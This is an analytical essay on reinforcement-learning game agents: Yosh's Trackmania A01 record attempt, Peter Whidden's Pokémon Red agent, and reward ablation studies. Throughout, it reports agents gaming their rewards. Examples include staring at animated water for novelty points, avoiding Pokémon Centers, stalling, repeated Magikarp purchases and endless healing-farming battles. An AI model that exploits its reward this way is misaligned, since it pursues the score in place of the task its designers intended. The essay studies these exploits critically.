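Half a second is a large gap on such a short and simple road, and 25 times the margin that Wirtual had worked for. Two drivers with nearly the same time may both be missing the same improvement. Hall of Dreams does not explain what Linesight's agent did differently, so the half second could have come from a movement technique, better lines through the bends or more practice. The gap does show that Yosh's agent could still have driven the road faster, even without the shortcuts.

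### A01 and the speedslide

A01 is a far more demanding test than a map Yosh built himself, because players had been competing on it since 2008. The human record, 23.79 seconds by a player named Eddie, had stood for two years. Dexerto reports that many considered it untouchable, partly because it was so far ahead of the second-best time.

The record depends on two speedslides. A speedslide is a high-speed drift in which the car gains speed faster than it would by driving straight. The drift angle has to be small. Trackmania Exchange's *Fullspeed Mapping Guide Part 1*, written for a newer version of the game, warns that a large angle slows the car down.

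On A01 the car barely reaches 400, the speed a speedslide needs to gain time, so an agent would get very little reward for a good speedslide and would lose time with a poor one.

At the start of 2024, Hall of Dreams predicted that an agent with no experience of any other track would find these two slides very hard to discover. It suggested training the agent first on very fast tracks, where speedslides are easier to find, and then moving it to A01. Random starting positions would help less, since the car would still be too slow for an easy slide wherever it started.

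Yosh's attempt in 2025 went through three stages, which Dexerto describes.

| Stage | Best time, seconds | Learned by the agent | Added by Yosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the whole track | 23.75 | All the driving | A reward for finishing faster |
| With the drift helper | 23.72 | The rest of the driving | Code that set the car's angle in a drift |
| Training by section, with a search | 23.64 | Fast driving in each section | The division into sections, the choice of the best results and a brute-force search |

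The agent needed just over 3,000 attempts to match the target time set by the game's developer, or some 20 hours of driving at about 24 seconds per attempt. By the 400-hour mark it was consistently within hundredths of a second of Eddie's record. If those were hours of game time, the agent had made about 60,000 attempts by then and spent 95% of its practice on the last small part of the improvement. It then finished a run in 23.75 seconds, 0.04 seconds faster than the human record.

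### Did the agent discover the speedslides?

The agent's time of 23.75 beat a record that requires two speedslides, so the agent almost certainly used them too, unless it found another way to save as much time. According to Dexerto, the agent trained from scratch on A01, so Hall of Dreams was wrong if its prediction meant that such an agent would miss the slides.

But the prediction was only that the slides would be very difficult to find, and the training results fit this quite well. TrackMania RL's fastest agent on A01 was still about a third of a second behind the human record, even with slide bonuses for part of its training. Yosh's agent needed hundreds of hours to reach that record.

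The agent may also have had help discovering the slides. Dexerto's short article mentions only a reward for completing the course faster, but Yosh had already taught one agent to drift with a temporary bonus and may have used one again during the 400 hours. A proper test of the prediction would be to train several agents on A01 with no slide bonus, train several others on a fast track first, and compare how long each group took to perform both slides.

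### The drift helper

The agent could slide by then, but not perfectly. It chose its inputs 20 times a second. If the speed of 400 is in kilometres an hour, the car travels about 5.5 metres between choices. The best angle for a speedslide falls within a narrow range, and the agent could not correct the car often enough to stay within it.

This limit came from the set-up, so more training would not have removed it. Yosh could have let the agent choose more often, but then it would have had to learn from many more decisions, each with less effect on the result. Instead, he wrote an automatic drift helper, an environment script that brought the car to the best angle for the agent. From then on, precise control of the slide was programmed rather than learned.

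With the helper, the agent's best time fell by only 0.03 seconds, from 23.75 to 23.72, but the agent beat Eddie's record in about half of its runs. That consistency is more impressive than the faster time, because a human driver may need thousands of attempts to set one such time. It also makes the 23.75 look less like a lucky run, although it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the helper.

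### Sections, a search and a seam in the road

Yosh next had the agent practise each section of the track separately and kept only the best result for each, so the agent no longer had to drive every section well in the same run. Suppose a track has five equal sections and the agent drives each one perfectly once in ten attempts. It would drive a perfect whole run once in 100,000 attempts, which at 24 seconds each would take about 28 days. If it practises the sections one at a time, starting each where the last perfect one ended, it needs only 50 short attempts on average, or about four minutes of driving.

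A weakness of the method is that the fastest way through one section may leave the car badly placed for the next. A driver sometimes has to give up a few hundredths of a second before a jump to land at a better angle. Whoever chooses the best results has to account for this, and Dexerto does not explain how Yosh did it.

The last improvement came from a brute-force search that Yosh ran, not from the agent. Makers of tool-assisted runs use this kind of search, which tries many variations of the inputs and keeps those that work. It found a tiny misalignment between two pieces of the road. A car that hits this seam correctly bounces just enough to start the downhill jump early, carrying a lot of speed. The final time was 23.64 seconds, which Dexerto says even tool-assisted runs had struggled to match.

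The agent had not found the seam in more than 400 hours, although the seam was on the track from the start and the agent must have driven over or close to it many thousands of times. A well-trained agent takes nearly the same line on every run. If the bounce needs a slightly different position or angle, and a near miss gains nothing, the agent isn't rewarded for moving toward it. A search that varies the inputs on purpose tries other lines without needing that reward. The agent's horizon was probably not the cause, because the benefit of an early jump arrives almost at once.

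According to Dexerto's article, the brute-force search found the seam, although the article ends by crediting the AI with the discovery. Yosh's agent may have learned to use the seam afterwards, or the search may have supplied the inputs for that part of the final run. Either way, the seam does not count as a glitch that a learning agent found unaided.

The final stage gained the most time. The agent finished 0.15 seconds ahead of Eddie's record, of which its own driving on the whole track accounted for 0.04, the drift helper for 0.03, and the sections and the search together for 0.08. In August 2025 a human player named Rollin, driving without any of these tools, finished A01 in 23.78 seconds, 0.01 faster than Eddie and 0.03 slower than the agent's best run before Yosh added his tools.

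## Peter Whidden's Pokémon Red agent and its repeatable luck

A run on Trackmania's A01 track takes less than 24 seconds, and the driver follows the road to the finish. Pokémon Red, released for Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996, takes many hours, and players have to work out much of the way. In 2023 Peter Whidden, a software engineer in Seattle, published a video about an agent he had trained to play it. The agent got through only a small part of the game, but it learned to catch its first wild Pokémon with a single throw every time, something speedrunners do deliberately.

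### Walking, battles and gyms

The player walks around a world of square tiles and catches creatures called Pokémon by throwing Poké Balls at them. Wild Pokémon appear at random in tall grass and caves and start a battle, in which the two sides take turns to attack. Winning earns experience, which raises a Pokémon's level and makes it stronger. A Pokémon that runs out of hit points faints, and the player can heal the whole team at a building called a Pokémon Center. The story leads through eight gyms, each with a strong trainer to beat. Brock runs the first gym, in Pewter City, and Misty runs the second, in Cerulean City, on the far side of a cave called Mt. Moon.

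Every step, menu choice and line of dialogue needs a button press. Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, collected 30 playthroughs by skilled people for *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The players needed an average of about 5,400 decisions to beat Brock and 11,200 to reach Cerulean City. In the paper's version of the game, each decision takes 0.4 seconds, with a button held for 8 frames and then released for 16.

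### Forty games at once

Peter Whidden published the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* on 8 October 2023. The agent saw the screen, pressed the same buttons as a human player and was trained with PPO. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, each session covered two hours of game time, or about 18,000 decisions. A sped-up emulator ran each session in about six minutes, and Whidden ran 40 sessions at once.

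This gave the agent 800 hours of play for every real hour. At that rate, the project's total of 50,000 game hours would take less than three days, not counting time to update the network or revise the rewards. It is unclear whether the total includes hours played by versions that Whidden abandoned.

Pleines and colleagues report that the video's agent played much longer sessions, each fixed at 81,920 decisions, or about nine hours. Whidden may have lengthened the sessions at some point.

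An early README from Whidden's repository, *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red!*, warns that training can use up to about 100 GB of memory by default, which is more than an ordinary home computer has. It adds that the agent's behaviour may be degenerate for up to the first 50 rounds of training, and that Whidden had lacked the time and resources to look for better settings. If a round was one two-hour session in each of the 40 games, 50 rounds were 4,000 hours of play. Some of the agent's total playing time may therefore reflect untuned settings rather than the difficulty of the game.

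Whidden also skipped the opening of the game. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* reports that he gave the agent the water Pokémon Squirtle and started it after an early errand in which the player fetches a parcel from the next town and brings it back. The errand would have been awkward for an agent rewarded for seeing new things, because half of it retraces the player's route. The Sonic agents had the same difficulty with turning back.

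### A reward for new screens

Whidden's first reward was for exploration. The program compared each screen with those the agent had already seen, and gave the agent a point if enough pixels differed.

The agent left the starting area and then stopped near some water, because the program rewarded new screens and counted the water's changing pixels as new. If three characters wander about in a scene, each with ten places to stand, and the water has eight animation phases, the scene can produce 8,000 different screens while the player stands still. 80 Level's *AI Learns to Play Pokemon Red* reports that staying there earned the agent more reward than exploring did, so Whidden had to change the reward rules.

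One simple fix is to require a larger difference between screens before rewarding the agent. A step shifts almost the whole picture, while a ripple changes only part of it, so with a suitable threshold the agent can earn a reward for the step but not for the ripple.

Rewarding new screens got the agent out of Pallet Town, where it started, and eventually through Viridian Forest to Pewter City. But battles delayed its exploration, so at first it ran away from every wild Pokémon it met.

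### A reward for levels

To make the agent fight, Whidden added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon it carried. The agent began to win battles and catch Pokémon, because both raised the total.

The agent then pressed buttons at the computer in the Pokémon Center, where players can store Pokémon, and deposited some of its party. This sharply reduced the party's total level, and so the reward. GamesRadar reports that the agent avoided Pokémon Centers afterwards and so never healed its team.

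Averaging can explain this episode, which the video's chapter list calls "PC Trauma". If one visit in twenty ended with the loss of 15 levels, each worth one point, the agent would lose an average of 0.75 points per visit. Healing brought no immediate reward. It helped the agent win battles much later, but the agent could not easily connect those wins with the visit.

The original level reward was close to the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. It took away points for a lost level and presumably gave them back for a recovered one. An agent that stored a Pokémon and then withdrew it would therefore have ended up with about the same total reward as before, but an agent that stays out of the building never learns to withdraw one.

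Whidden changed the reward again, and the agent went back to healing its party. GamesRadar's article doesn't describe the new rule. Rewarding the agent only when its party's total level reaches a new high would remove the penalty for depositing a Pokémon, much as OpenAI's researchers stopped penalizing Sonic for running left.

### Stalling and Magikarp

The agent also seems to have stalled when it lost a battle. A viewer recalled in a comment on Whidden's video that it would not press A, the button that dismisses the game's messages, after losing. If the penalty for a defeat came only after the last message, the agent could delay the penalty until the session ended by not pressing A. Discounting future penalties would also make any delay worthwhile. This explanation is a guess, because the comment doesn't mention a penalty.

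Shortly before Mt. Moon, a man sells the player a Magikarp for far too much money. The fish is famously useless when caught, since its only move does nothing. But it comes at level 5, so buying it immediately raised the total level of the agent's party by five without a battle. According to GamesRadar, the agent bought it more than 10,000 times.

The salesman sells only one Magikarp in each game, so those purchases took more than 10,000 sessions. If each session lasted two hours, 50,000 hours of play would include 25,000 sessions, and the agent would have bought the fish in about 40% of them, even though many early sessions never got that far. Nine-hour sessions would give only about 5,500, which is too few, so sessions must have been closer to two hours long for most of the training.

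Buying Magikarp was a minor exploit of the reward. It raised the score without making the party much stronger, and a speedrunner has no use for a weak Pokémon that takes time and money to buy. Unlike the bicycle agent's circling, it could raise the score only once per game, so it didn't stop the agent from progressing.

### Brock and the right move

Brock uses rock Pokémon, which resist ordinary attacks but are weak to water attacks. Squirtle can learn a water attack, but the agent had to select it from the menu, and the agent had won its earlier battles without doing so.

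The agent got past this by accident. In one session, Squirtle had used up every move except a water attack when it met Brock, so it used that and won. The agent learned how to beat the gym from such games. The move was almost certainly Bubble, which Squirtle learns at level 8, although GamesRadar calls it Bubblebeam. Players get Bubblebeam from Misty, whom the agent never reached.

The agent found this tactic on its own, although Whidden had made it possible by choosing Squirtle. Beating Brock took about 7,000 game hours, or 3,500 two-hour sessions. An experienced player already knows that water beats rock, but the agent couldn't see this rule or any explanation of it, so it had to wait for a battle in which it had no other choice.

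### A catch on the first throw

Whidden noticed that the agent always took the same path from Pallet Town to its first wild Pokémon. The path looked senseless until he saw that after that exact series of button presses, the agent could always catch the Pokémon with one Poké Ball.

This works because the game's random numbers are not truly random. The Cave of Dragonflies' *Gen I Capture RNG Mechanics* explains how the first Pokémon games produce them. A counter called the divider register runs from 0 to 255 and starts again, going up by one more than 16,000 times a second. To get a new random number, the game adds the counter to the old one:

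a′ = (a + d + c) mod 256

Here a is the old random number, d is the value of the divider register, and c is the carry bit, a 0 or 1 left over from the processor's last calculation. "Mod 256" means the sum starts again from 0 after 255. If a is 123, d is 12 and c is 1, the new number is 136. The game does this once every frame, and again whenever it needs a number.

The formula doesn't include the player's button presses, but they determine what the game is doing, and therefore when it generates a number and what the counter has reached by then. The counter wraps around slightly more than once per frame, so an action even one frame later will usually get a different value. But if the game starts from exactly the same state and receives the same button presses on the same frames, every number will be the same, so the same Pokémon will appear at the same step and the same throw will catch it.

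According to The Cave of Dragonflies, a Poké Ball has about a one in three chance of catching a very common Pokémon, such as a Rattata, at full health. The agent could easily have hit on a successful sequence in its early sessions. But chance can't explain the repetition, because at those odds ten first-throw catches in a row would happen about once in 59,000 tries.

The level reward reinforced the sequence because a catch added the new Pokémon's levels to the total. PPO then made all the decisions leading up to the catch more likely, including pointless detours. A variation that led to a failed throw earned less. Training could therefore settle on a strange path without the network representing a random number.

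### How speedrunners manipulate luck

Speedrunners call this luck manipulation or RNG manipulation, after the random number generator. Glitch City Laboratories, an archive of research on Pokémon glitches, calls the generator's internal state its seed and notes that timing differences of about a sixtieth of a second can change the results. A runner who knows the seed can work out what will happen next.

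In some later Pokémon games, players can calculate in advance how to get the Pokémon they want. Bulbapedia's *Pseudorandom number generation* explains that they search for a seed that produces it, then start the game in a way that gives them that seed and act on the right frame. On the Nintendo DS, the seed depends on the date, the time and how long the player waits before pressing "Continue". Scientific American's *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere* describes how players use such methods to find Pokémon that would otherwise take great luck or patience.

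Makers of tool-assisted runs can instead use a brute-force search, as Yosh did on A01. In *I'm having trouble grasping RNG manipulation in Pokemon Blue*, a TASVideos forum thread about a game almost identical to Pokémon Red, one participant explains that a leading runner uses a bot that makes millions of attempts with different inputs to find ones that quickly produce the result he wants. This is closer to what Whidden's agent did, since both tried inputs and kept the ones that worked. But the bot starts each attempt from a saved state and searches for a specific lucky result, whereas the agent played whole sessions and was rewarded only for its levels.

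The agent also had an advantage over a human runner because its program pressed every button at a fixed interval, so it never had to time anything. A person has to press buttons on the right frames by hand, which is much of the difficulty of luck manipulation in a live speedrun.

### Did the agent understand the generator?

GamesRadar credits the agent with learning a skill that speedrunners spend years developing. Pleines and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a player who behaves deterministically gets a deterministic game and that a trained agent could use this.

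The agent almost certainly memorized a lucky sequence. It saw the screen, which shows neither the divider register nor the last random number. From a different starting state, it could not have detected that its usual path no longer worked, let alone worked out a new one.

Human runners often do much the same. Someone who performs a known manipulation follows a fixed list of steps from a known start and need not calculate anything. But if the start or the goal changes, players who know how the generator works can look for a new list that produces another Pokémon, while Whidden's agent would have to go back to trial and error.

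Its luck was also limited to the beginning of the game. During training, PPO picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so an agent rarely repeats a long sequence exactly. If the catch came after 60 decisions and the agent picked its most likely button 99% of the time, it would complete the sequence in 55% of its sessions. At 95%, it would complete it in fewer than 5%. Even at 99%, it would complete a sequence of 1,000 decisions only about once in 23,000 sessions. Almost any different button changes the timing and therefore the random outcomes that follow, which is probably why the fixed path ended at the first catch.

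This explanation would be easy to test by changing the generator's state at the start of each session. The Game Boy emulator PyBoy has such an option for another game, in its *Pokemon Pinball wrapper*, which lets a program set the divider register to a chosen value or randomize it at each reset. If the Pokémon Red agent had only memorized a sequence, randomizing the register should bring its first-throw catches down to about the ordinary rate. If it kept catching Pokémon on the first throw, it would have to be getting information about the generator from the screen, which is hard to imagine.

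The Farama Foundation, which maintains a standard set of Atari games for reinforcement learning, counters this kind of memorization with "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Sticky actions, like OpenAI's random delays in the Sonic contest, would have made Whidden's agent more robust but ruled out its most interesting trick.

The agent found the trick on its own. Whidden gave no reward for exact timing or repeated luck and had not expected the behaviour, though he made it possible by starting every session from the same state. No one has reported how much time the lucky catch saved, and apart from discounting, little in the reward favoured saving time.

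### Mt. Moon and the later code

After Brock, Whidden kept training the agent to see how far it would get. It went deep into Mt. Moon but had not found the way out after 50,000 game hours, so at the time of the video it had never reached Cerulean City, where the second gym is.

The exploration reward is a more likely cause of this than the session length alone. The skilled players in the 2025 paper reached Cerulean City after an average of 11,200 decisions, or about 75 minutes of play, well within two hours. But the passages of Mt. Moon look much alike, so a new one may differ too little from the screens already seen to earn the agent a point. If Whidden's repair stopped the agent from watching the water by raising how much a screen had to differ to be rewarded, it would have made this problem worse.

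Whidden kept working on the code after the video, and the later results are easy to confuse with the original one. The README in NickDixon37's copy of the repository describes an update of 21 October 2023, less than two weeks after the video. That version could beat Brock, the first gym leader, with 16 processor cores and about 20 GB of memory, a fifth of the earlier maximum. According to the README, an early form of a second version, V2, sometimes reached Cerulean City.

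Whidden released V2 in October 2024. His current README, *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, published under the name PWhiddy, lists reaching Cerulean among V2's improvements, along with faster training and lower memory use. V2 rewards the agent for reaching new map coordinates and no longer compares screens, so entering a new tunnel earns a reward even if it looks like the last one, and rippling water earns nothing.

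This fits the explanation that similar-looking screens had held the agent back in Mt. Moon. But V2 also includes other changes, so we can't tell from its success how much the new exploration reward contributed. The README claims only that the agent reaches Cerulean City, not that it beats Misty.

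## Reward ablations in Pokémon Red: which exploit follows from which reward

Whidden changed his rewards one after another as problems came up, so it is hard to tell which reward caused which behaviour. In their 2025 paper, Pleines and colleagues ran ablations, removing or rescaling one reward at a time and counting what the agent then did. This is the closest any project on these games has come to a controlled experiment on rewards.

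### Fourteen versions, five runs each

The task covers about the first fifth of the game. It starts after the parcel errand, and in most versions the agent already has Squirtle. Seven milestones measure the agent's progress: reaching Viridian Forest, beating Brock, reaching Mt. Moon, arriving in Cerulean City, beating Misty, helping a character named Bill turn back into a human, and defeating a thief from the gang Team Rocket.

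The agent sees a small greyscale picture of the screen and a map of the places it has visited. It also receives a list of completed events and its Pokémon's hit points and levels, but not their species or moves.

Pleines and colleagues trained each of 14 versions five times with different random seeds, which change the chance events in training. They tested each run for 30 episodes at each of 25 points and compared the results with 30 playthroughs by skilled people. A training run took about 36 hours, except for a version with memory, which averaged 24 days because it had to run without a graphics card. The 70 runs would have taken about seven months if done one after another. Few hobbyists would have the computing time to test their rewards this way.

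An episode begins with a limit of 10,240 decisions, or 68 minutes of play, and each completed event adds 2,048 decisions, or nearly 14 minutes. Because the limit grows this way, the 32 copies of the game restart at different times. With a fixed length, they would all restart together, and the agent would practise the same stretch in every copy and might forget the rest.

### The four rewards

The agent earns 2 points for each completed event, such as winning an important battle or advancing a quest. It earns 0.005 points for each map coordinate it visits for the first time in an episode, so 400 new coordinates earn as much as one event. As in Whidden's V2, rippling water earns nothing.

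The healing reward is

R_heal = 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP

where HP stands for hit points and the sum runs over the party of up to six Pokémon. The program pays it only when hit points go up. Restoring one Pokémon from almost nothing earns nearly 2.5 points, more than an event, and the agent loses nothing when the Pokémon gets hurt again. The healing reward therefore has the same flaw as the bicycle bonus.

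If L is the total level of the party, the level reward is

R_level = 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4)

Each level is worth 0.5 points until the party's levels total 22, which Pleines and colleagues considered a reasonable strength for facing Misty, and 0.125 points after that. The lower rate discourages the agent from fighting wild Pokémon indefinitely.

The table gives the main results. The percentages are shares of test episodes.

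| Version | Milestones, out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Helped Bill | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23 |
| Baseline, with Squirtle | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 11% | 13 |
| No level reward | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 32% | 12 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 1 |
| Baseline, with Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
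| Ten times the navigation reward | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| No navigation reward | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Pleines and colleagues took these figures from the test point where each version completed the most milestones. This somewhat overstates how well every version performed, especially the unstable ones.

### Too little exploration and too much

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited an average of 35 coordinates, compared with 4,275 for the baseline, and reached no milestone in any run. This confirms that an agent rewarded only for events, levels and healing will rarely find enough of those rewards by chance to learn the route.

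Multiplying the navigation reward by ten hurt performance almost as much. Forty new coordinates now earned as much reward as an event, and the agent's strongest Pokémon reached only level 9 on average, compared with 27.5 for the baseline. The agent rarely beat Brock. It even explored less than the baseline, reaching 3,284 coordinates, because the road beyond Pewter City stays closed until the player wins that battle. More generally, exploration rewards help when other rewards are rare, but an agent may then optimize for exploration itself, as Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues describe in *Minding Motivation*.

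Whidden's agent did better with this stronger reward in its fixed nine-hour episodes. When Pleines and colleagues gave their agent the same fixed length, it too reached Cerulean City, although it avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring. This is probably because an agent with about an hour can spend much of it exploring new areas before Brock, whereas an agent with nine hours runs out of new areas and has to get past him. So the same reward can produce a different route when only the episode length changes.

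### Endless battles with Zubat

Bulbasaur can learn Leech Seed, a move that drains an opponent's hit points each turn and gives them to Bulbasaur. Zubat, which lives in Mt. Moon, has a similar move, Leech Life. When the two fight, each keeps draining the other, and the battle can go on almost forever. The agent learned to seek out these battles and collect the healing reward repeatedly. Shortly before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center for one more heal.

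There were plenty of opponents. *PokéAI* (2025), which tested a different kind of agent in the same cave, reports that 79% of the wild Pokémon there are Zubat.

With the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agent averaged 399 heals per episode and never reached Cerulean City. When Pleines and colleagues removed that reward, the agent healed about 9 times and reached the city in 26% of episodes. It also completed 6.2 more events and visited about 2,500 more coordinates, which together added 25 points. The farming agent could match those points if each of its extra heals restored about 2.6% of one Pokémon's hit points. Farming was therefore very probably the better policy under the reward as written, even before discounting, which favours small rewards now over reaching a city an hour later.

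The exploit also appeared outside Mt. Moon. In each of three setups (starting with Charmander, adding memory, and letting the agent choose its starter), the agent in at least one of five runs fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and went home to have the player's mother heal its team. This helps explain the large differences between seeds. The agent that chose its own starter beat Brock in 79% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between runs. Four runs at about 98% and one at zero would give almost the same figures, so there may have been no run close to the average.

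Removing the healing reward stopped the farming, but the Squirtle agent then almost never used a Pokémon Center. When every Pokémon in the party faints, the player restarts at the last Center they used, or at home in Pallet Town if they have not used one. The agent's whole party fainted about ten times per episode, and each time it had to walk back from Pallet Town. It still reached Cerulean City in 91% of episodes, but took about 3,500 more decisions than the baseline and beat Misty far less often.

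Subtracting points for lost hit points would give the reward nearly the safe form that Ng, Harada and Russell described, so the cycle of damage and healing would earn almost nothing. But an agent that loses points in battle might avoid fighting, just as Whidden's agent stayed away from Pokémon Centers after losing points in one. Pleines and colleagues conclude only that the reward needs rethinking so that the agent uses the Centers more strategically.

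### Did the level reward help at all?

The agent trained without the level reward had the highest milestone score, 4.60 compared with the baseline's 4.19. Its strongest Pokémon reached nearly the same level as the baseline's, because compulsory and optional trainer battles supply enough experience this early in the game. It tended to run from wild Pokémon and carried 1.6 Pokémon on average, compared with the baseline's 3.5.

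The version without the level reward led by 0.41 milestones, which could easily be chance with five runs per version and a standard deviation of 0.7 between its runs. Its published score also doesn't match its rates for the separate milestones, which add up to only 4.31 even if every episode reached Viridian Forest, whereas the baseline's rates add up to its stated 4.19. At 4.31, the version without the level reward would rank below one with faster text, which scored 4.40.

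The evidence that the level reward slowed the agent is a little better. Without it, the agent reached Cerulean City in 21,352 decisions, about 26 minutes sooner than the baseline, but still took nearly twice as long as the humans. Pleines and colleagues point out that a small party becomes a handicap later in the game, and the experiment stops before then. The level reward could therefore be useless for the first fifth of the game but necessary for the rest.

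### The nearest starter

In one version, the agent began earlier and chose its first Pokémon from three on a table. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, but the agent consistently took Charmander. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press than Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more.

The discount factor explains the choice. Picking any starter completes an event, worth 2 points. With γ = 0.997, receiving those points one decision later costs

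2 × (1 − 0.997) = 0.006

Beating Brock also earns 2 points, but takes more than 3,000 decisions. Its value at the moment of choosing is at most

2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

Even if Squirtle guaranteed the win and Charmander made it impossible, the extra button press would lose the agent about 25 times as much reward as the win would add. Choosing also earns the level reward for the new Pokémon, so waiting loses even more.

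Pleines and colleagues tried four discount factors before settling on 0.997. The same calculation shows how differently an ideal learner would see the choice under each:

| Discount factor γ | Cost of receiving 2 points one decision later | Present value of 2 points after 3,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.00024 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 0.9995 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

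With a discount factor of 0.999, Squirtle would be worth the extra button press if it improved the chance of beating Brock by more than about two percentage points. But a higher discount factor also makes the agent's estimates less reliable, because it has to predict rewards much further ahead, through thousands of uncertain battles and turns. The team presumably kept 0.997 because the agent learned better overall. The agent also trained on stretches of 2,048 decisions, so the choice of starter and the battle with Brock never appeared in the same stretch.

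Discounting made the agent slower here, although it is meant to encourage speed. Without the healing reward, and so without the distortion from farming, the Charmander agent needed 11,694 decisions to beat Brock and the Squirtle agent needed 5,497. Choosing Charmander saved one button press, or 0.4 seconds, but delayed the win by about 41 minutes. With the healing reward, the difference was about ten minutes, but the Charmander agent beat Brock in only 69% of episodes.

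Human runners choose Squirtle. The route guide Exarion (2018), in *[OUTDATED] Any% Glitchless (basic)* has the player fight one weak wild Pokémon on the first road so that Squirtle learns Bubble in time for Brock. The fight slows the run at first, but the benefit comes two towns later. A glitchless tool-assisted run of Pokémon Blue from 2021 also starts with Squirtle. In the TASVideos discussion of that run, one participant explains that Charmander falls far behind after the road east of Pewter City because its moves are much worse.

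Pleines and colleagues suggest hierarchical training, in which the agent treats a whole sequence of button presses, such as choosing a starter, as one decision. Choosing any of the three starters would then take the same number of decisions, which would remove the bias towards the nearest one. But a reward 3,000 presses later would still be hard to connect with the choice unless the other decisions also covered more presses.

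### Faster text and unnecessary waiting

Exarion's guide begins in the options menu, where the player sets the text speed to fast and turns off battle animations. Pleines and colleagues changed both settings for one version of their agent. That version beat Brock after 3,753 decisions, a third fewer than the baseline and fewer than the human average of 5,403. It reached Cerulean City after 18,523 decisions.

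The creators supplied this time-saver. The agent had the Start button, so it could have opened the menu and changed the settings, but the paper does not report that it did. It would have had to find a few exact button presses in a menu that earns no reward, and the change would then have saved a fraction of a second at a time over the following hours.

The faster version also visited Pokémon Centers an average of 111 times per episode, compared with about 13 for humans, and the number varied widely between runs. It still had the second-highest milestone score. An agent can evidently waste a lot of time on healing and still get through the game, at least when the episode is long enough.

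The agent can also save time when a Pokémon evolves, or changes into a stronger form. Evolution lasts for about 15 of the agent's decisions, and pressing B once cancels it. The agent sometimes pressed B at the right moment, apparently by chance. Cancelling saves six seconds but leaves the Pokémon weaker, so it is not always worthwhile, even for a speedrunner.

### Leaving Misty behind

After Mt. Moon, the player can beat Misty and help Bill in either order, but only helping Bill opens the road to Vermilion City, where the third gym is. Over the part of the game that the experiment covers, an agent that skips Misty avoids a hard battle and reaches Vermilion sooner.

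It is harder to establish that the agents chose to skip Misty. The baseline beat her more often than it helped Bill. The Charmander agent beat her in only 2% of episodes, but her water Pokémon are strong against a fire type, so it may have tried and lost. The best evidence comes from the version with memory, which helped Bill in 48% of episodes and beat Misty in 21%, so in at least 27% of episodes it helped Bill without beating Misty.

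Memory seems to have helped the agent finish the task at Bill's house. The player has to do three things there in the right order without leaving, or start again. The version with fast text visited the house in 71% of episodes and finished the task in 19%, while the version with memory visited in 49% and finished in 48%.

The reward gives an agent little incentive to go back and fight Misty. Her badge earns the same 2 points as an optional errand, and the coordinates around her gym earn nothing on a second visit. The baseline agent completed about 52 events per episode, slightly more than the humans' 50, but reached far fewer milestones. The event reward encouraged it to complete many events, only some of which advanced the game.

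Skipping Misty becomes a problem in Vermilion City, where a small tree blocks the way to the gym. The player removes it with Cut, a move obtained from the captain of a ship in the harbour. According to Bulbapedia's *HM01*, using Cut outside battle requires Misty's badge. The player cannot finish the game without Cut, according to Azure Heights, an older Pokémon reference site. The agent would therefore have to return to Cerulean City for a battle it had learned to avoid, probably thousands of decisions after leaving. With a discount factor of 0.997, trouble that far ahead could not affect its decision to leave.

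Human runners also postpone Misty, but only briefly. In Exarion's route, the player passes her gym, fights the trainers on the way to Bill, and uses an item to return to Cerulean City immediately. By then the team's main fighter has reached level 24 and learned Thrash, a powerful move that beats Misty quickly, and the runner takes her badge before going south. The agents also went to Bill first, but they did not come back to fight her.

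None of the agents used Cut, and Pleines and colleagues expect that learning it would require another reward, which could create new exploits. Speedrunners who allow glitches can get past even Brock without fighting him, but Pleines and colleagues mention no such glitch. They relied on counts of milestones, heals and visits, and did not watch the thousands of episodes or analyse which moves and items the agents used, so a trick like the lucky catch by Whidden's agent could have gone unnoticed.

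### Penalties for going in circles

Removing a reward is one way to deal with an exploit. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) instead kept their rewards for movement and added penalties for unwanted behaviour. They trained agents on three short tasks from the opening of Pokémon Red: leaving the player's house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival.

Mudireddy and Patibandla's early agents paced between two tiles to collect small movement rewards, pressed A constantly or did nothing. One learned to save the game when it reached the ground floor of the house. In response, the pair penalized visiting a tile more than three times, repeating a button pattern and returning to the same small area. They kept the penalties mild, mostly between 0.02 and 0.2 points, because larger ones had made training collapse.

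They then compared 1,000 episodes from before the change with 1,000 from after it, and the share with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. But an episode counted as having a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or the program detected a repeated pattern more than 20 times. These are nearly the same counts that triggered the penalties. The drop shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties, but an agent could wander aimlessly over a wide area without being counted as looping.

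Success at the tasks would be a better measure. With the finished system, the agent left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won the battle in about half. Mudireddy and Patibandla don't give the same figures for an agent without the penalties, so it is unknown how much the penalties helped the agent progress. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs, and the differences between seeds in the larger experiment show that a single good run can be misleading.

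Mudireddy and Patibandla's figures on button use have a similar weakness. Movement rose from 27.2% of actions to 68.2% after they penalized repeated presses and removed the Start and Select buttons. Removing the two buttons can explain only a small part of the rise, since all actions other than movement, A and doing nothing had made up 12.3% of the total. They also report that entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent used its buttons, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, which they treat as a gain of about 50% in exploration efficiency. But the percentages they give for the earlier agent imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits. If so, the agent's button use became slightly less even, as expected of an agent that now spends most of its time walking.

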